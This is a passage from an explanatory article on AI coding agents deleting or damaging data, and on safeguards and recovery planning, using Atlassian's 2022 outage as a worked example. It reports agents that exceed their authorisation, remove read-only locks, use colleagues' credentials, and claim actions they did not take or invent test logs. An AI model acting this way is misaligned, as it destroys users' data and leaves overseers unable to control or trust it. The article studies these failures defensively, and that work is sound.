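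Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, which pauses for confirmation before it continues. Changing the model within one product made less difference, at most about 16 percentage points. Pausing didn't seem to reduce task completion, which was about 75% in OpenHands and 70% in Claude Code, although the OpenHands figures leave out runs that timed out.

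These rates don't show how often agents delete data, because Qu and colleagues also counted actions such as reading private files. When people rechecked a sample, about a quarter of the runs that the scoring program had flagged were fine. The products also differ in ways other than whether they ask. Still, a 25-fold difference between products using the same model suggests that the software around a model can prevent many of its mistakes.

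An agent can also follow instructions as uncritically as a script. In a test from *AgentAbstain* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash received instructions that began with archiving a single file and ended with permanently deleting everything in the documents folder. The model did both without asking, so it deleted the archive it had just made. A person would probably have suspected a mistake in the instructions.

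### The case that agents change a lot

Speed is the weakest reason to treat agents differently. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, but the command would have run just as fast if a person had sent it. GitLab's engineer emptied a server in seconds, and at Atlassian even 23 minutes was too short for anyone to step in.

Agents differ from scripts much more in how they respond when something blocks them. A script that meets a locked file normally stops with an error. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested what agents do in that situation. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each off partway, and had a second model simulate both the user and the computer from that point. The agent then found that it couldn't write to a file it needed to change.

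The three models in the test got around the lock in 87% to 94% of runs. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra found that someone had marked the file as unchangeable. It removed the mark, edited the file and continued for about sixty more messages without telling the user.

Some users would have been happy with that, because the task required the change and nobody had said the lock was deliberate. So Lim and Neo repeated the test with a written rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then left the lock alone every time, but Kimi K3 still got around it in 13 of 100 runs. The locked file was simulated, so rates on real computers may differ, but a lock that the agent's own account can remove is weak protection.

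OpenAI found a similar problem in its own use of GPT-5.6, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. A user had approved deleting three named virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it picked three others, stopped the programs running on them and deleted their workspaces, which may have held unsaved work. A script given names that matched no machines would have reported that they didn't exist and deleted nothing.

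Blocking particular commands doesn't solve this, because an agent that can't run `rm` can delete the same file with a line of Python. In 77 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, agents could use the command line to get around restrictions on their other tools.

Agents may also use credentials that nobody meant them to have, as one did at PocketOS. Lim and Neo tested agents whose own login failed while a colleague's login was in a nearby file. The agents used the colleague's login in only 1% to 6% of runs. In some runs they never found it, so the rate among agents that found it must be higher.

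This has happened outside tests too. After its models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, OpenAI reviewed their activity and found that they had also used publicly exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services. A script is unlikely to find a password in an old settings file because it opens only the files its author listed, but an agent looking for a way to finish its task may read every file in the folder.

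Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, searched 16,586 fault reports about AI coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures. Of these, 134 involved destructive operations, 100 involved getting around access controls, and 170 caused data loss. These categories overlap and, like Cyera's collection, the figures can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

### Many agents and one mistake

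A company may run far more agent tasks than it has scripts. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes something important once in 10,000 tasks. A developer who gives it five tasks a day would probably never see this, but a company running 500 a day should expect it about every three weeks.

Copies of one model can also make the same mistake in many places. Anthropic tested this by taking sessions in which an agent had acted destructively, rewinding them to just before that action, and letting a model choose again. According to *Claude Code*, a web page that summarises the results, Claude Opus 4.6 acted destructively again in at least 40% of attempts. A newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, did so in roughly 15% to 25%. Anthropic had chosen these sessions because they went wrong, so the rates in ordinary work should be far lower. But if agents at 100 companies faced the same situation, dozens might make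 the same mistake.

A faulty script is even more consistent, as in the case where Google Music users lost songs. But a script usually runs at one company, while people at thousands of companies use the same model. No known case involves one mistake repeated across many companies. The closest example is the reports about GPT-5.6, in which several developers lost data to one model in a short time, but they were doing different things.

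The risk also changes whenever a company switches models, and it doesn't always fall. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 found that the model went beyond what users wanted more often than GPT-5.5 did. GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September 2026, did much better. In OpenAI's test of models facing a difficult or impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target it had permission to work on 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely to cause harm such as data loss in realistic office tasks.

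That is real progress, but a score of zero on one test doesn't rule out rare failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that seeing no failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A company can't test a model in every situation its staff will put it in, but it can easily check whether a set of credentials opens the backup store.

Clear instructions also help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded its authority in 3.9% of runs when it had a statement of what the user had authorised, and in 15.8% when Qu and colleagues removed that statement. The effect seems to depend on the task, because for another model it shrank from 17 percentage points to under 3 in a larger and more varied test. Agents can also lose instructions in long sessions, when the software shortens earlier text to make room and a rule from the start disappears. Zhong and colleagues found this in 28 reports.

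On balance, the old safeguards still work if a system outside the agent's control enforces them. A backup in an account the agent can't open is as safe from an agent as from a script. Safeguards are weaker if they rely on a program stopping at an error, or on nobody looking in an old file for a password. A company should plan for what an agent could do with everything it can access, even if its task is small.

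### Whether agents could speed up the recovery

Agents might also make recovery faster, because much of the delay at Atlassian came from writing programs to restore the sites. On 13 April 2022, eight days after the deletion, Stephen Deasy still called the restoration "semi-automated". The next day he said automation had made it much faster. If an agent could have written the same programs in a day or two, hundreds of customers might have got their sites back a week earlier.

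There seems to be no public account of a mass deletion in which agents did this. The closest evidence is an experiment by Zhong and colleagues, who built a file system that sets an agent's changes aside until a person accepts them. The agent can see and undo the changes each command made. They gave agents 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, such as a command that also deleted unrelated files. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the damage looked to the agent like part of the task, but the user could still reject the changes.

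Agents can often repair their own damage if someone has already built a way to undo it. Rebuilding hundreds of sites from backups is much harder, because the tools don't exist yet and the parts depend on one another. Agents' success at repairs still suggests that they could help with looking for damage, which took up most of the recovery at Pixar.

Agents can also make a recovery worse. In Railway's experience, an agent that has made a mistake tends to keep going, where a person would stop and ask for help. Al Hasan and Biswas studied 547 incidents. In 86 of them, an agent claimed without evidence to have done something, and in 53 an agent invented evidence, such as fake test logs. In one incident, an agent said it had reversed a change to a settings file when it hadn't. If an agent falsely said it had restored a customer's site, staff might hand over a broken site.

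An agent that helps with recovery should therefore work on a duplicate of the surviving copy, with credentials that can't change the original. Staff also need to check its work without relying on its report, for example by counting rows.

### A worked estimate from Atlassian's figures

As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose an agent had the same access as Atlassian's script in April 2022 and received the same wrong list of 883 sites. Atlassian took about nine days to start restoring sites by its faster method, and then restored about 200 a day.

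| Scenario | Sites deleted | Building the tools | Restoring the sites | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone stops the deletion at the first warning | 307 | 9 days | 1½ days | About 10½ days |
| The deletion finishes in seconds | 883 | 9 days | 4½ days | About 13½ days |
| It finishes in seconds, but the tools are ready on day one | 883 | None | 4½ days | About 5 days, with a small margin |
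| It finishes in seconds, and the credentials also reach the backups | 883 | Unknown | Unknown | Depends on an outside copy; without one, no limit |

Stopping at the first warning would save 576 sites but shorten the longest wait by only three days, because staff would have to build the same tools for 307 sites as for 883. Having the tools ready would shorten that wait by nine days.

The first row is also optimistic, because someone would have had to stop the deletion in the same minute as the first complaint. Atlassian's support staff replied to that customer at 08:31, half an hour after the script had finished. The second row is therefore fairly close to what happened in 2022, even though the real script took 23 minutes. Atlassian says the actual outage lasted up to 14 days.

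If agents had written and tested the tools in two days, the wait in the second row would have fallen from about 13½ days to 6½, assuming nothing else became the bottleneck. If the tools had been ready on day one, Atlassian's support engineers would also have had to start checking sites that day, and they would have needed each customer's contact details.

Five days may also be too low, since the estimate based on users instead of sites was about eight.

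In the last row, recovery time depends on what other people kept. If another company held a complete and recent copy, staff could fetch it and then start the five days of work. If only some customers had exported their data, those customers could start again from that, and the others might wait while engineers searched the disks, not knowing whether anything was left. Atlassian didn't have to rely on outside copies in 2022 because no script could alter its backups.

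The same calculation works for a smaller company. Suppose it has 40 client databases, each takes an hour and a half to restore, and staff can restore two at a time. If an agent deleted all 40, restoring them would take about 30 hours, plus the time needed to notice the deletion, find the backups and check the results. If nobody has timed a restore, both the hour and a half and the total are guesses.

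### Which safeguards would have helped

| Safeguard | Cases where it would probably have helped | Cases where it would have done little |
|---|---|---|
| Soft delete on every route | Atlassian, PocketOS, UniSuper | The Railway customer whose tables disappeared inside a working database |
| Separate credentials for backups | PocketOS, DataTalks.Club | Atlassian, whose backups survived anyway |
| A check on the type of object | Atlassian | PocketOS, GitLab |
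| Batch limits with pauses | Atlassian, the 48,218 project files | PocketOS, GitLab |
| Rehearsed bulk restores | Atlassian, UniSuper | *The Challenge*, which had no working backup |

A company that can't do all of this before it lets an agent start should begin with the separate backup, because that prevents permanent loss even if everything else fails. Soft delete probably comes next, since it can cut recovery from days to minutes. Rehearsals matter most for companies like Atlassian that store many customers' data together.

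Separate credentials protect a backup only from people and programs that aren't supposed to have access to it. At Kyoto University, the backup program itself deleted the files, and it needed access to both copies to work. Storage that prevents deletion for a fixed period would have been safer there.

Checking the type of object would have stopped Atlassian's script at the first site. It wouldn't have helped PocketOS, where the agent meant to delete a volume but deleted the wrong one. If the check rejects a request because the ID belongs to a site, a script stops, but an agent might change the request to say "site" and try again. Requiring different credentials for deleting a site is safer.

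Atlassian cut the number of systems that could delete sites, but its customer support systems kept that permission. A company might well give support work to an agent.

A limit on the number of items in a batch doesn't prevent the deletion of one large item. The agent at PocketOS deleted one volume and GitLab's engineer deleted one folder, so a limit of 50 deletions wouldn't have stopped either. A limit based on the amount of data, or on how many customers use it, would have stopped both. That limit should apply to everything an account deletes in a day, since an agent that can't delete 883 sites at once may split them into 18 batches.

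A pause also works only if someone reads the request. In 80 of Zhong and colleagues' reports, the user had let the agent act without approval, often because answering hundreds of requests in a session was too tiresome. In another 31, the request showed a command, but the user could tell little from it about what would happen. A user is much less likely to approve "Delete 883 sites used by 50,000 people" by accident than a line of code. People also switch protection off when it gets in the way. One user of the programming tool Cursor turned off delete protection to let the agent clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

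### Legal duties and deletions inside a database

Companies sometimes have to destroy data, so they can't rely on soft delete alone. That is why Atlassian's script had a permanent mode. Sometimes a company can wait before destroying the data. If it has 30 days to erase a customer's records, for example, it can hide them for 14 days and still destroy them in time. But it needs a way to delete permanently, and an agent shouldn't have the credentials for it.

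Backups make it harder to erase people's data on request. A company that keeps backups for 90 days still holds the erased records for up to 90 days after erasing them, and the law may or may not allow that. Restoring an old backup can also bring back data that the company had erased. Staff therefore need a list of those erasures, stored outside the database, so they can repeat them after a restore.

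Most of these safeguards, including Railway's 48-hour delay, don't cover deletions inside a database. After losing their tables this way, docrocket-mad suggested that Railway set up its databases to catch destructive commands, or regularly export the databases to storage elsewhere.

The export is more dependable than a check inside the database. PostgreSQL can run a check whenever someone tries to drop a table, but the check doesn't run on a `DELETE` that removes every row, and anyone with an administrator account can turn it off. An agent that only needs to read and add records can use an account without permission to change or delete them. If the agent must delete rows, the company needs point-in-time recovery, with the backups and transaction log stored where the agent can't reach them.
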